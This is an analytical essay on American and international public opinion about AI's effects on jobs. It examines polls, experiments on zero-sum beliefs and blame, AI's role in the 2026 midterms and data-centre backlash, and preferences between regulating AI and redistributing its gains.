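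That argument is stronger for consumers than for employees. If software does an hour of a worker's daily tasks, the employer usually decides how the worker spends that hour. Software that sets the order in which warehouse staff pick items may take decisions away from them without freeing any of their time, so a worker who sees the software's autonomy as a personal loss could be right.

Nyilasy and colleagues found two ways to reduce aversion. One was to "unfix" people's idea of autonomy, so that they no longer saw it as a fixed amount shared between people and machines. The other was to align the technology's goals with the user's. With this second approach, people may still think the machine has taken some of their control, but that matters less if the machine uses it for what they want. In a workplace, this would depend on whether workers trust the employer who sets the software's goals.

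*Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026), a conference poster, summarises ten studies in which zero-sum beliefs about people and AI led to aversion to AI. These beliefs made AI seem a greater threat to human identity, or people's sense of what makes humans special. People defended themselves either by denying that AI was competent or by refusing to identify with it. The effect was stronger when AI outperformed people and for tasks that both people and AI do. It was weaker for dangerous tasks, perhaps because few people base their self-respect on work they would rather avoid.

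Competence denial could affect opinion polls too. Gallup asked about a set of tasks in both 2023 and 2026, from driving a car to giving medical advice. Americans still think AI does worse than people at all of them, although the share who think so has fallen for several. Some respondents may be protecting their pride, while others may have had bad experiences with a chatbot.

Money can do less for people who believe AI threatens their autonomy or identity than for people who believe it threatens their income. A translator whose lost pay is fully replaced by a transfer still loses the sense of being better than any machine at a hard skill. If AI's superiority makes this threat stronger, better AI could increase aversion to it even while raising incomes. Even a well-paid shareholder in an AI company could believe that AI's gain is their loss. For people whose identity depends on being the best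 at something, that belief is accurate, because one party can move up a ranking only if another moves down.

These studies measured how people reacted to AI and how willing they were to use it. The results are only indirect evidence about support for regulation, because refusing to use a product is a much smaller step than wanting the government to restrict it.

### How question wording shapes the answers

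The wording of a question can make the public look more zero-sum than it is. Critics have accused Blue Rose Research, the polling firm of the Democratic data analyst David Shor, of wording questions this way. For *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), the firm surveyed 6,594 people online in March 2026 and asked which of two priorities should matter more to the government in managing the growth of AI. The table gives percentages for the whole sample and three groups of voters.

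| Priority in brief | All | Harris voters | Swing voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund new jobs and basic benefits for workers who lose jobs to AI, even if this limits tech companies' AI profits | 58 | 67 | 56 | 50 |
| Give tech companies incentives to outcompete the world, even if they profit while eliminating US jobs | 20 | 15 | 23 | 24 |
| Not sure | 22 | 18 | 21 | 26 |

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours rapid innovation, objected in *Polling as Propaganda* that the poll's question "presupposes a zero-sum conflict between workers and tech companies". The criticism is sound, because a respondent who wanted the companies to keep innovating and to share the proceeds could only choose "not sure". The 58 percent therefore shows whose side people take when they have to choose between workers and companies, but not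 whether they think the choice is necessary.

ITIF argues instead that higher productivity from technology broadly raises living standards over time. That doesn't settle the matter either, because average living standards can rise while the people whose jobs disappear suffer lasting losses, and the Blue Rose question was about those people.

Some of ITIF's other objections are weaker. It accuses Blue Rose of priming respondents with talk of a rigged economy and then counting their agreement as confirmation. But the firm measured the belief that America is "rigged for the elite" (64 percent) in a separate survey in December 2025, and it offered respondents the opposing view that things are mostly fair. ITIF also cites a loaded phrase about AI stacking the deck, but that phrase comes from the commentary on the results in the firm's slides, and there is no sign that respondents saw it.

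ITIF also says that Blue Rose buried its most balanced result, in which 44 percent were optimistic about the future development of AI and 41 percent were pessimistic. But when asked another question on the same slide, about AI's long-term impact on society as a whole, 18 percent gave an optimistic answer and 39 percent a pessimistic one. The two results differ so much that each side could pick the one that suited it, and neither reliably measures how hopeful Americans are.

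Blue Rose's work does have a partisan purpose. Its final slide compares how well different kinds of video increase support for Democrats. Its sample script claims that AI is projected to eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years, which, as ITIF points out, is far from mainstream economic estimates. This is a good reason to be suspicious of the firm's choice of questions, but it doesn't change the answers people gave.

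Blue Rose found more concern about losing a job to AI than about losing a job for any reason. When the firm asked about respondents or their family members losing a job in the next year, 52 percent were concerned. When it asked about the same thing happening "because of artificial intelligence", 56 percent were. These answers are logically inconsistent, because anyone who loses a job to AI has lost a job. Respondents were probably reacting to the mention of AI as well as judging the risk.

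The firm also asked how much people trusted leaders in government and the technology industry who say that AI's productivity will benefit everyone. Thirty-six percent trusted them at least somewhat, and 56 percent distrusted them. This question comes closer to measuring who people think will gain, but some respondents may have agreed with the statement and distrusted the people making it.

Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find* interpreted the forced choice as a sign that the public had rejected trickle-down economics. Pollsters could test how well the wording supports that conclusion by giving half the respondents the two original options and the other half a third as well, such as encouraging AI and taxing part of the gains to support workers who lose their jobs. If the new option drew away most of the 58 percent, the original result would reflect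 the question's wording more than a belief that workers and companies must be in conflict.

Most people expect job losses even without such wording. Pew Research Center (2026) varied the order of "more jobs" and "fewer jobs" between respondents and let them say that AI would make little difference or that they weren't sure. Even so, 71 percent expected fewer jobs.

### Whom people blame

Before AI was widely discussed, political scientists worried that people would blame the wrong cause for jobs lost to automation. In *Misattributed blame*, Wu (2021) matched about 2,650 respondents to the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large academic survey, with published estimates of how easily computers could take over their occupations. Workers at higher risk were more opposed to free trade agreements and more in favour of reducing immigration, even after controlling for education, income,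 party and attitudes to other ethnic groups.

Wu argues that machines made these workers feel insecure, but that they blamed foreigners. Politicians talked far more about trade and immigration than about automation, and most people liked technology for its convenience. Only three of 3,650 answers to an open question about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology. The pattern also held among people such as waiters and teachers, who face little competition from imports and so have less economic reason to oppose trade.

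That last result is weaker evidence about immigration, because immigrants work in restaurants and a waiter who wants fewer immigrants may be thinking about competition for that job. The survey also does not show that a fear of machines came first. People in jobs that computers could easily take over may differ from others in ways that Wu's controls did not capture, and some of those differences could make them hostile to trade and immigration for cultural reasons.

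If workers blame foreigners because they overlook machines, telling them about machines should change their minds. The political scientist Baobao Zhang tested this in three experiments, described in Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). Participants saw evidence that automation was by far the greater threat to jobs, but their views on trade and immigration did not change. Zhang concluded that economic anxiety may not be the main reason for these views, and that people may feel threatened by immigrants and foreign workers as groups. The experiments don't refute Wu, since a short text may be too weak to change an opinion formed over years, but they make it harder to believe that better information alone would lead workers to blame machines instead of foreigners.

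The 2016 pattern may also be a poor guide to AI, because the workers are different. Wu rated mainly routine and less skilled jobs as high risk, but in the Philadelphia Fed's survey, people with postgraduate degrees were the most likely to say that AI was affecting their jobs. Educated Americans tend to be more favourable to trade, and they may be less inclined to blame foreigners for AI's effects on them. People also no longer overlook automation. When Americans described their concerns in their own words for Ladreit's *Perceptions of US Labor Market Trends*, automation was the biggest worry about the future of work among supporters of both parties.

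Until recently, Americans were lenient towards companies that automated. In *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022), reading a story about automation did not make respondents want more government intervention. They did not consider automation especially unfair to workers, and they thought firms were justified in doing it. *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2024) found that people supported AI more than globalisation, based on research with over 6,000 Americans and Canadians. But support for AI fell when the researchers linked it to job losses, which suggests that the leniency depended on technology bringing benefits.

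Polls from 2026 show much less goodwill towards business. Gallup found that only 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier. In the Blue Rose poll, 55 percent said that tech companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should be financially responsible for the American jobs it eliminates, while 24 percent preferred to let them profit as much as the market allows. As in the firm's other forced choice, each answer combined separate ideas. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that people think AI companies promote their products for a range of reasons, from making everyday tasks easier to replacing human workers altogether.

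The public also distrusts the government. Two thirds of Americans in the CBS poll doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67 percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI in an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Distrust of companies and distrust of government can be the same complaint, as when Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the reporters that the government was just going to let the companies "do whatever they want". In the December 2025 poll that Axios described, 49 percent of voters thought that Trump's AI policies served big technology companies, and 13 percent thought that families or workers benefited the most.

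None of these figures comes from a question that asked people to compare the blame due to companies and government with that due to immigrants and foreign workers. A survey could describe a layoff caused by AI and ask respondents to divide 100 points of blame among the employer, the AI company, the government, immigrants and workers abroad. A second group could do the same for an identical layoff with no cause given. If the second group gave immigrants more points, that would fit Wu's theory, which suggests that people blame immigrants when they don't know the cause.

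People can also blame the workers themselves. *Public support for assistance for workers displaced by technology* surveyed a representative sample of Americans about a person described as having lost a job to technology, a foreign worker or a domestic worker. Respondents considered the person less at fault when the replacement was technology or a foreign worker than when it was a domestic worker, and this judgement helped explain their support for unemployment benefits. They apparently saw being replaced by a machine more as bad luck, and being outperformed by another American as a personal failure.

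AI may also give opponents of immigration a new argument. Magistro and colleagues point to the Parti Québécois, a Canadian party that proposed to fill labour shortages with automation and robots instead of immigrants. Voters who accept that idea think machines take jobs from immigrants, to the benefit of the native-born. This is as zero-sum as the belief that immigrants take jobs from the native-born, but it gives voters a reason to favour AI.

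Blame also seems to follow party politics. Magistro and colleagues reported in 2024 that Republicans were more sceptical of AI when it threatened jobs, while Democrats were generally optimistic even then. Konduparty reports that by June 2026, 61 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans feared that someone in their household would lose a job to AI. In its annual ranking of company reputations, Axios (2026) found that Republicans rated OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, 12 points higher than Democrats did, up from 1 point in 2024. The questions differ, so the size of the reversal is uncertain, but its timing fits the change of president in January 2025. The reversal also fits Davidai and Ongis's finding that people adopt zero-sum beliefs when it suits their side.

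Employers may also influence whom the public blames, because they usually give the first explanation for a layoff. Brutger and Guisinger (2021) argue that the reasons given in news reports, such as foreign competition, costly government policies or changing markets, affect whom the public holds responsible and which policies it wants. They designed an experiment around General Motors factory closings in the United States and Canada to test this. If the same holds for AI, companies that cut staff after a bad year face a trade-off in explaining why. Crediting AI may please investors who want to see efficiency, but it also tells the public that the company gained from cutting those jobs.

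## How concern about AI turns into votes and campaigns

In the summer of 2026, 58 percent of Americans expected AI to be bad for jobs over the next ten years, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults. After the midterm elections that November, a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal found that AI drove the votes of only 1 percent, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. A worry that most people share can therefore have little effect on how they vote. For a worry to divide voters between parties, enough of them must rank it above other worries, hold someone responsible for it and see parties that offer different answers.

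### An experiment with political speeches

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a politician takes up the subject. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Of these, 3,304 read no text, and the rest each read one of three short speeches by an invented politician.

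The optimistic speech promised higher productivity, new jobs and "increasing opportunities for everyone". The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and benefits concentrated "in the hands of tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech called the future uncertain and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers. The pessimistic speech comes close to testing zero-sum belief, because workers lose in it while owners gain, but none of the three is a clean test.

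Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the speeches. Among people who had read no speech, 64 percent wanted intervention and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition (17 percent the pessimistic one, 16 percent the balanced one and 12 percent the optimistic one). The table shows how each speech changed these answers, in percentage points. Changes marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

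| Outcome | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 (n.s.) |
| Would sign the optimistic petition | −1.3 (n.s.) | −3.4 | −0.9 (n.s.) |
| Would sign the balanced petition | +0.6 (n.s.) | +1.3 (n.s.) | +0.8 (n.s.) |
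| Would sign the pessimistic petition | −2.3 | −1.4 (n.s.) | +0.9 (n.s.) |

Only two of the speeches made people less willing to sign, although according to the paper's subtitle, politicizing AI "reduces mobilization potential". The pessimistic speech, which most resembles what candidates said in 2026, had no clear effect on signing and may even have encouraged it. Everyone who read a speech had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, which could have made them less willing to do anything more. Comparing the speeches with each other avoids this problem, and readers of the pessimistic speech were nearly 4 points more willing to sign than readers of the optimistic one.

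The optimistic speech reduced support for the pessimistic petition but did not increase support for the optimistic one. That would be a good result for a company that mainly wants governments to leave it alone, but of little use to one that needs voters to defend it.

The petitions were real, but the effects in the table are on what people said they would do. About 43 percent of the sample said they would sign, and only 320 people, or 3 percent, did. Of those 320, 52 percent chose the balanced petition, 36 percent the pessimistic one and 12 percent the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues could not link the signatures to the speeches, so nobody knows whether any of the speeches changed what people did.

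The speeches also narrowed some divisions of opinion. Among people who read nothing, 45 percent were willing to sign a petition, and 64 percent of those chose the optimistic or the pessimistic one. That share fell to about 58 percent after the balanced speech and about 60 percent after the optimistic speech, but hardly changed after the pessimistic speech. People also tended to move towards the middle. The optimistic speech reduced the demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic. The pessimistic speech raised concern about jobs mostly among people who had been optimistic, perhaps partly because those who already feared for jobs had little room to become more worried. These results don't measure division between parties, and the effects did not depend significantly on whether respondents leaned left or right.

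All three speeches slightly raised support for regulating technology companies, for redistribution and for education. The optimistic speech had this effect too, so the cause was probably just having to think about AI. About two months later, there was no remaining effect on policy views among the 2,991 respondents who were surveyed again. But voters may hear the same message for months during a campaign, which is far more exposure than a single speech.

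Battiston and colleagues present their results as a reason for politicians to keep quiet about AI. In the United States, AI has since become a campaign issue. An NPR analysis found that campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on advertisements mentioning data centres between January and early September 2026 (MPR News, *Voters are fed up with data centers*, 2026). The contrast between the optimistic and pessimistic speeches may well still hold, because the public has become gloomier about AI and jobs since 2024. But the claim that AI is a poor campaign subject is now harder to defend, at least when candidates talk about a local data centre instead of technology in general. Repeating the experiment with a speech about a local data centre would show how much that difference matters.

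### Where the parties' voters differ

The Annenberg survey's figures from June and July 2026 show that the parties' supporters, including people who lean towards a party, agree on the direction of AI policy but differ moderately in how strongly they feel. Despite that gap, the survey is often read as showing that AI does not divide the parties.

| View | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
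| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80 | 58 | 22 |
| Would oppose new data centres in their area | 69 | 54 | 15 |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 66 | 50 | 16 |
| AI will be bad for the environment | 58 | 37 | 21 |
| AI will be bad for the United States overall | 41 | 36 | 5 |

Between February–March and June–July, the share of Republicans opposed to new data centres in their area rose from 39 to 54 percent, while opposition among Democrats rose from 57 to 69 percent. A Republican candidate who defends the current level of regulation, or welcomes a data centre, now disagrees with most of the party's voters. Candidates of both parties therefore have reason to take similar positions, which gives voters less of a choice. Political scientists call a subject on which most people want the same thing a valence issue. On such issues, parties compete over who would do a better job, and voters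 judge them by how much they trust each one.

Americans divide more by party over whom they trust on AI regulation than over regulation itself. In its spring survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans thought so (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*). This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy, but it was three times the gap on regulation itself. Neither party had a clear lead among voters as a whole. In a New York Times/Siena poll that Rothschild (2026) describes in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, 42 percent trusted Republicans more on AI and 40 percent trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. Republicans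 led by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30.

Battiston and colleagues cite studies by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and others that found a correlation between beliefs about AI's effect on jobs and political preferences in the United States and Canada. The Annenberg results, with their 16-point party gap on jobs, are consistent with this. But as the previous section described, the parties swapped places on AI and jobs between 2024 and 2026, so the correlation is unlikely to reflect a settled position in either party.

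### How candidates, workers and companies describe the conflict

Democrats often presented AI as something that powerful companies do to a community. Paige Cognetti, who ran for a competitive House seat in Pennsylvania, said in an advertisement that big companies had "taken what they wanted" from the state in the past and that residents had to deal with the mess (Garekar, 2026, *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*). This message may be negative-sum rather than zero-sum, because nobody gains from the mess. An advertisement in Texas opened with someone asking a chatbot about electricity (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms*).

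Republicans were split over AI. Lissner (2026), in *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America*, sums up President Trump's approach to AI infrastructure as "build, baby, build". Trump's executive order of December 2025 threatened to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws "threaten to stymie innovation". On this view, the conflict is between the United States and its rivals, and Americans are supposed to gain together. But the Republican senators Josh Hawley, Katie Britt and Marsha Blackburn called for tougher regulation of AI, and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed data centres alongside the socialist senator Bernie Sanders. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reports that by August, candidates in both parties were hurrying to distance themselves from projects that their own leaders had courted.

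Young union members in Michigan talked about their own careers. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, heard "so much stress and fear about what it means for my workplace", especially from young working-class people. Some worried about taking on debt to learn a skill that AI would make worthless. At a post-election Newsweek webinar that Mills reported on, the moderator asked what policymakers could offer them. Mamo conceded that there was no robust set of answers yet, and that it was hard even to establish when automation had caused a job loss.

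That difficulty helps explain why candidates talked so much about data centres, although job losses worry people at least as much. It is easier to campaign against a data centre, which has an address, an owner and a local council that can refuse permission, than against the loss of jobs that employers never advertise. Promising to protect workers from machines may also win fewer votes than promising to protect them from foreigners. In an earlier study, which Battiston and colleagues cite, Borwein and co-authors found that automation and AI did less than offshoring to raise support for candidates who would protect workers. That result may be out of date as well if voters now blame technology companies more readily.

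AI companies disagree in public about regulation and fund rival political networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Nick Penniman, the founder of the reform group Issue One, paraphrases some industry leaders' message as "set rules for us, but don't really" and doubts that they want much regulation.

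Messages that promise gains for everyone have had limited success. Brent Buchanan, who runs Cygnal, said that some focus-group participants were unmoved when told that data centres support services such as GPS navigation and Netflix. They replied that those services already worked fine and asked why more data centres were needed. Their reply is reasonable, because a positive-sum argument needs to offer listeners a gain they do not already have, and this one did not. Mamo thinks technology executives made matters worse by warning of mass job losses without explaining how AI would help ordinary people. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily told The Atlantic for *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026) that many Americans are "not convinced they're going to be the winners", and that they base this on the past 20 years of technology.

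### What the money bought

Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI industry super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, Stan reports. The $250 million figure in many headlines also includes spending by the cryptocurrency industry, which was $170 million according to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. For example, the costly and unsuccessful attempt to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate in Ohio was mostly a crypto project.

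The largest fight over AI took place in June, in a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future, the industry's network for lighter regulation, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York State's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network still got a nominee who favours safety rules. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept.

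The networks were much more cautious in the general election. The Intercept found that by late October, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most the industry spent on such a race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline," won the election.

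Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But in the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either network lost, including those on Public First's side. Republicans lost almost every competitive race that year, so these defeats are weak evidence of how voters felt about AI. The results do suggest that money could not make light regulation popular. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

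### AI in the 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, which Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes partly to anger over data centres. Most of the polling points to other causes. CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that economic issues hurt Trump's party. In NBC's exit poll, nearly a third of voters named the state of democracy as the country's most important issue (Note, 2026, *One-third of voters — and nearly 8 in 10 Democrats*). The economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey just before the vote (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*).

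Even so, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote. This is compatible with Cygnal's figure of 1 percent, because a voter can call several subjects major factors but can rank only one top. Data centres are also a narrower subject than AI, and some voters will have counted them under electricity bills and the cost of living.

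CBS's finding that most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats doesn't support its claim that the opposition benefited the party. If 54 percent of all voters chose Democrats and views on data centres were unrelated to voting, 54 percent of opponents would still have voted Democratic. To show a benefit, a pollster would have to find that opponents were more likely than other voters to choose Democrats, or to have switched to them since the last election, and rule out other reasons for the difference. Most Republicans also opposed data centres, and they still voted overwhelmingly Republican.

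Better evidence of an advantage comes from an exit poll that Hart Research conducted for Climate Power, a climate advocacy group. Democrats had a 21-point lead on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power had an interest in the result, but even if the lead is accurate, its effect on the election would be small. If AI decided 1 percent of votes, and those voters favoured Democrats by 21 points, the Democratic margin would grow by about 0.2 points (0.01 × 21). If AI decided 5 percent of votes, the margin would grow by about 1 point, enough to change the winner only in very close races.

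Concern turned into votes very easily where people could vote on data centres directly, without having to weigh AI against inflation or choose a party. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped get them built. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement. Persily saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in these votes. Places that hold such a ballot usually have a dispute already, so the results probably overstate national opposition. They also don't show that AI brought anyone to the polls who would otherwise have stayed at home.

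Worry about AI could also affect elections even if voters don't mention it. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, found that workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to call the political system "rigged". The increase was steeper among people who valued their work for its purpose, company or status than among those who worked mainly for the money. The survey can't show which came first, because people who already distrust politics may also expect the worst from AI. If the fear does come first, it would help the party out of power, which in 2026 was the Democrats. Mamo described voters who felt the world was spinning "less and less in their control", which fits a protest vote against the party in power better than a vote for any AI policy.

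*Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) reports that the Democratic coalition was united against Trump but split over which issues matter most. Still, when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. These findings suggest that a party could be tough on AI with little political risk, but has little reason to make it its main issue.

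### A comparison with Germany

German parties had hardly begun to compete over AI when Battiston and colleagues studied them. The team sorted party leaders' Facebook posts since 2020 by topic, along with the Social Democrats' and Christian Democrats' programmes for the 2025 election. AI and automation barely featured in the posts or the programmes, although the election took place more than two years after ChatGPT's release. Italian parties' programmes mentioned them just as little, but those date from 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

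German voters also responded less to the speeches. The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by a statistically insignificant 2.7 points in Germany, compared with 6.3 in the United States and 10.8 in Italy. It made Germans 7 points more likely to mention job losses, so they took in the message, but fewer concluded that politicians should act.

Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties stay quiet about AI because they cannot tell who its winners and losers will be, and so do not know which voters to address. American politicians faced the same uncertainty in 2026. They did not have to resolve it when a data centre was proposed, because the people living nearby had already decided whether they would win or lose.

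## Support for regulating and slowing AI

Someone who believes that AI companies gain because workers lose could want the government either to prevent the losses or to let the change go ahead and make the winners pay for them. A restrictive policy tries to protect existing jobs or communities by slowing, taxing or banning the use of AI. Which remedy makes sense depends on how the person thinks AI affects total output.

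The table uses the three changes from the first section, where workers began with 60 units and owners with 40. It compares a ban, which puts everyone back where they started, with the largest transfer owners could pay without becoming worse off than before AI.

| Type of change | Workers with no policy | Workers after a ban | Workers after the largest transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-sum | 55 | 60 | 70 |
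| Zero-sum | 55 | 60 | 60 |
| Negative-sum | 50 | 60 | 55 |

If the change is zero-sum, a ban and a transfer are equally good for workers. The ban is clearly better for them only if the change is negative-sum, and the transfer is clearly better only if it is positive-sum. The American index of zero-sum belief counts negative-sum beliefs as zero-sum, so it would group the people with the best reason to want a ban with people who have no reason to prefer it to a transfer.

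The last column also assumes that owners pay. A worker who sees a probability p of receiving a transfer of 10 expects 55 + 10p, which exceeds the 60 from a ban only if p is above one half. A worker can therefore accept that AI makes the economy bigger and still want to ban it because owners seem unlikely to share the gains. This view may be common, since most respondents in the Blue Rose poll distrusted leaders who said AI's productivity would benefit everyone.

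Chinoy and colleagues found that zero-sum beliefs are associated with support for both transfers from the rich and limits on immigration. With AI, people could favor transfers from its owners, who resemble the rich, or limits on the software, which resembles a new competitor for jobs. Research on other issues therefore doesn't settle which remedy people would choose for AI.

### Four types of belief about AI

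The closest evidence on this choice comes from a November 2023 YouGov survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) uses it to examine whom people expect AI to help and harm. The questions covered prices, product quality, wages and hiring, and whether AI would complement workers or replace them.

The researchers sorted the answers with latent class analysis. This method assumes the population contains a few hidden groups, each with its own typical answers, and estimates how big the groups are and who probably belongs to each. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. In one, 80 percent expect AI to replace workers and 80 percent expect it to harm consumers, and in the other both figures are 20 percent. If the two answers are unrelated within each group, someone who expects both harms has a 94 percent chance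 of belonging to the first group, since 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.94.

In *Mapping the Mindsets*, Magistro (2026) finds four groups in the data. Complementers see AI as a tool that makes people more capable, while Substituters see it as a direct replacement for human labour. Skeptics doubt that AI will have its promised effects, and Uncertains are undecided. According to Borwein and colleagues, a "significant portion" of the public sees AI as a threat that will replace workers' skills and harm consumers.

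People who saw a threat tended to prefer policies that delay job losses to policies that help workers adapt. Substituters in particular were more likely to support automation taxes and heavy regulation of AI. In *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, Dolan (2026) also lists outright bans on some automated systems among the policies that delay losses, and lists education, retraining and financial help for people changing industries among those that help workers adapt.

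This is roughly what one would expect from the table. A person who expects AI to hurt both workers and consumers sees few gains to share, so stopping it looks better than redistributing the proceeds. But the survey does not measure zero-sum belief, because a Substituter can expect AI to replace workers without thinking that companies profit by making workers poorer, and might expect the companies to lose money too.

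Substituters were also more likely to want limits on immigration, even though immigration has no obvious connection to AI. A general zero-sum mindset would explain this, since people with that mindset would see both immigrants and machines as rivals for the same jobs. A wish for protection from any competition would also explain it, and the survey did not include questions that could distinguish the two explanations.

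The findings on party are probably out of date. In 2023 the belief types divided voters along party lines, but the parties' supporters have since swapped positions on AI and jobs. The link between seeing AI as a threat and wanting limits on it may last longer, because it depends on what people expect AI to do rather than on which party is in power. Magistro, Borwein and R. Michael Alvarez have started a two-year project to track the beliefs. If they interview the same people repeatedly, they could also see whether the beliefs change before the policy views do.

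Politicians seem to see AI differently from the people they represent. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* reports parallel surveys of 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians most often thought technology complements workers, and they favoured long-term policies. Constituents were more likely to think it replaces workers and to want protection from short-term harm. Differences in the make-up of the two groups did not explain the gap.

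Politicians don't usually expect to lose their own jobs to AI, which may make it easier for them to focus on the long term. Experience also seems to matter, since local politicians were more sceptical of technology's economic benefits in communities where earlier automation had been heavy. If AI displaces workers in more places, some of the officials who now favour adaptation may adopt their constituents' view.

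### Jobs against prices

Limiting AI may protect jobs but also make goods more expensive. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues used a conjoint survey experiment to test how people weigh these effects. Respondents judged packages of randomly varied changes in employment and prices, so their choices showed how much each mattered to them. The cause of the changes was either generative AI or offshoring (moving work abroad).

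In every scenario, respondents reacted to price changes at least as strongly as to job changes. Self-interest could explain this. A household that spends $60,000 a year loses $600 if prices rise by 1 percent. If 1 percent of jobs disappear, a worker earning $60,000 has a one in 100 chance of losing that income. If finding a new job takes six months, the average loss is $300. The price rise is also certain, while most people assume they will keep their jobs.

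A law that saves jobs but raises prices could lose support quickly, even among people who think AI enriches owners at workers' expense. Most polls on regulation don't mention any cost, so they are a poor guide to how much support a real restriction would have. For now, though, households have little reason to defend AI on the basis of prices. Data centres have made memory chips, and therefore computers, more expensive, and few shoppers can point to anything that AI has made cheaper.

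Respondents preferred AI to offshoring, Democrats most clearly, while Republicans and Canadians were more divided. One possible reason is that people tend to be more zero-sum about rival groups than about objects. Offshoring gives the lost job to a worker in another country, while no other worker visibly gets a job that AI takes over. The experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation. The experiment and the four belief types also came from the same 2023 survey, so the two results don't confirm each other independently.

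### When the threat becomes personal

Earlier evidence suggested that automation does little to change what people want from government. In August and September 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, Ladreit surveyed 2,977 Americans. Everyone read a short news story about a food company laying off a fifth of its workforce. One version gave no reason for the layoffs, while in the other, the company was replacing workers with machines.

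Attributing layoffs to machines made almost no difference to policy support. Support for taxing and regulating firms rose by 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.08. Support for retraining, financial aid, tariffs and limits on immigration did not change. Because the comparison group also read about mass layoffs, the experiment shows that the cause of a layoff made little difference, but it doesn't measure how layoffs themselves affect support. About three quarters of the group that read no reason for the layoffs supported retraining and financial aid, and 84 percent thought firms should probably or definitely be responsible for helping the workers.

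Another of Ladreit's questions asked respondents either to accept that companies replace people with cheaper and better robots or to ask for a cap on the number of jobs that robots take over. The story about machines raised the share who thought firms were justified from 36 to 40 percent. About 60 percent still chose limits, so even in 2022 most of the sample favoured some restriction when it was one of only two options. Ladreit reads the increase as a sign that people find automation fair, which is true of the change but not of the majority's answer.

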